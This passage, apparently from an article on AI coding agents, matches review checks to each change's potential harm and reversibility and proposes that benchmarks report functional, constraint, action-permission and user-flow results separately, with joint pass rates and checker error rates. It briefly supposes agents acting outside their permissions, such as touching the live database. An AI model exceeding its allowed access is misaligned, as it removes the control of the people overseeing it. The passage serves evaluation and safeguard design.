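The team then has to decide which checks each change needs, based on how much harm the change could do and whether anyone could undo it. The size of the patch is a poor guide, because the unguarded refund was a single line.

A new colour for the cancel button can do little harm and takes a minute to reverse, so the ordinary tests and a quick look are enough. A shortcut on the revenue page is also easy to reverse, but it might give managers wrong figures for months before anyone noticed. That page needs a dependency rule, which takes little effort and catches the shortcut immediately.

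Because the cancel feature moves money, it needs the test with another customer's order, a check of the browser flow, a security-minded reviewer and a gradual release. A script that deletes old orders from the live database is the most dangerous of all, even if it is only three lines long. A gradual release offers little protection here, so before running the script the team needs a backup it has tried restoring, a trial run on a copy, and a person to approve the exact command. The agent should never have the password for the live database.

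### What a benchmark should report

Most coding benchmarks publish a single pass rate, which can't tell a team which of these checks it needs. A benchmark could report four results separately:

- Functional: does the code do what the task asked?
- Constraint: does it follow the project's rules, including those on architecture and security?
- Action: did the agent stay within its permissions while working?
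- User flow: can a person finish the task in the running application?

The benchmark should also count the tasks that pass all four checks, because this joint success rate can't be calculated from the four separate rates. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks for function, 70% for constraints, 90% for actions and 75% for user flows. If the failures overlap as much as possible, 70% of tasks pass all four checks. If no task fails more than one check, the failures add up to 20 + 30 + 10 + 25 = 85%, and only 15% of tasks pass all four.

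A benchmark should also state how many tasks each check applied to, because some tasks have no relevant constraint or no user interface. Counting these as passes or failures would distort the result, as it did in SWE-Shield. For actions, the benchmark should count completed and blocked violations separately.

Finally, benchmark developers should run their checks on solutions already known to be good or bad and publish the error rates. If a check rejects 5% of good solutions, a perfect agent would score 95% on it. If the agent had to pass four such checks and their errors were independent, it would succeed only 81% of the time (0.95⁴).
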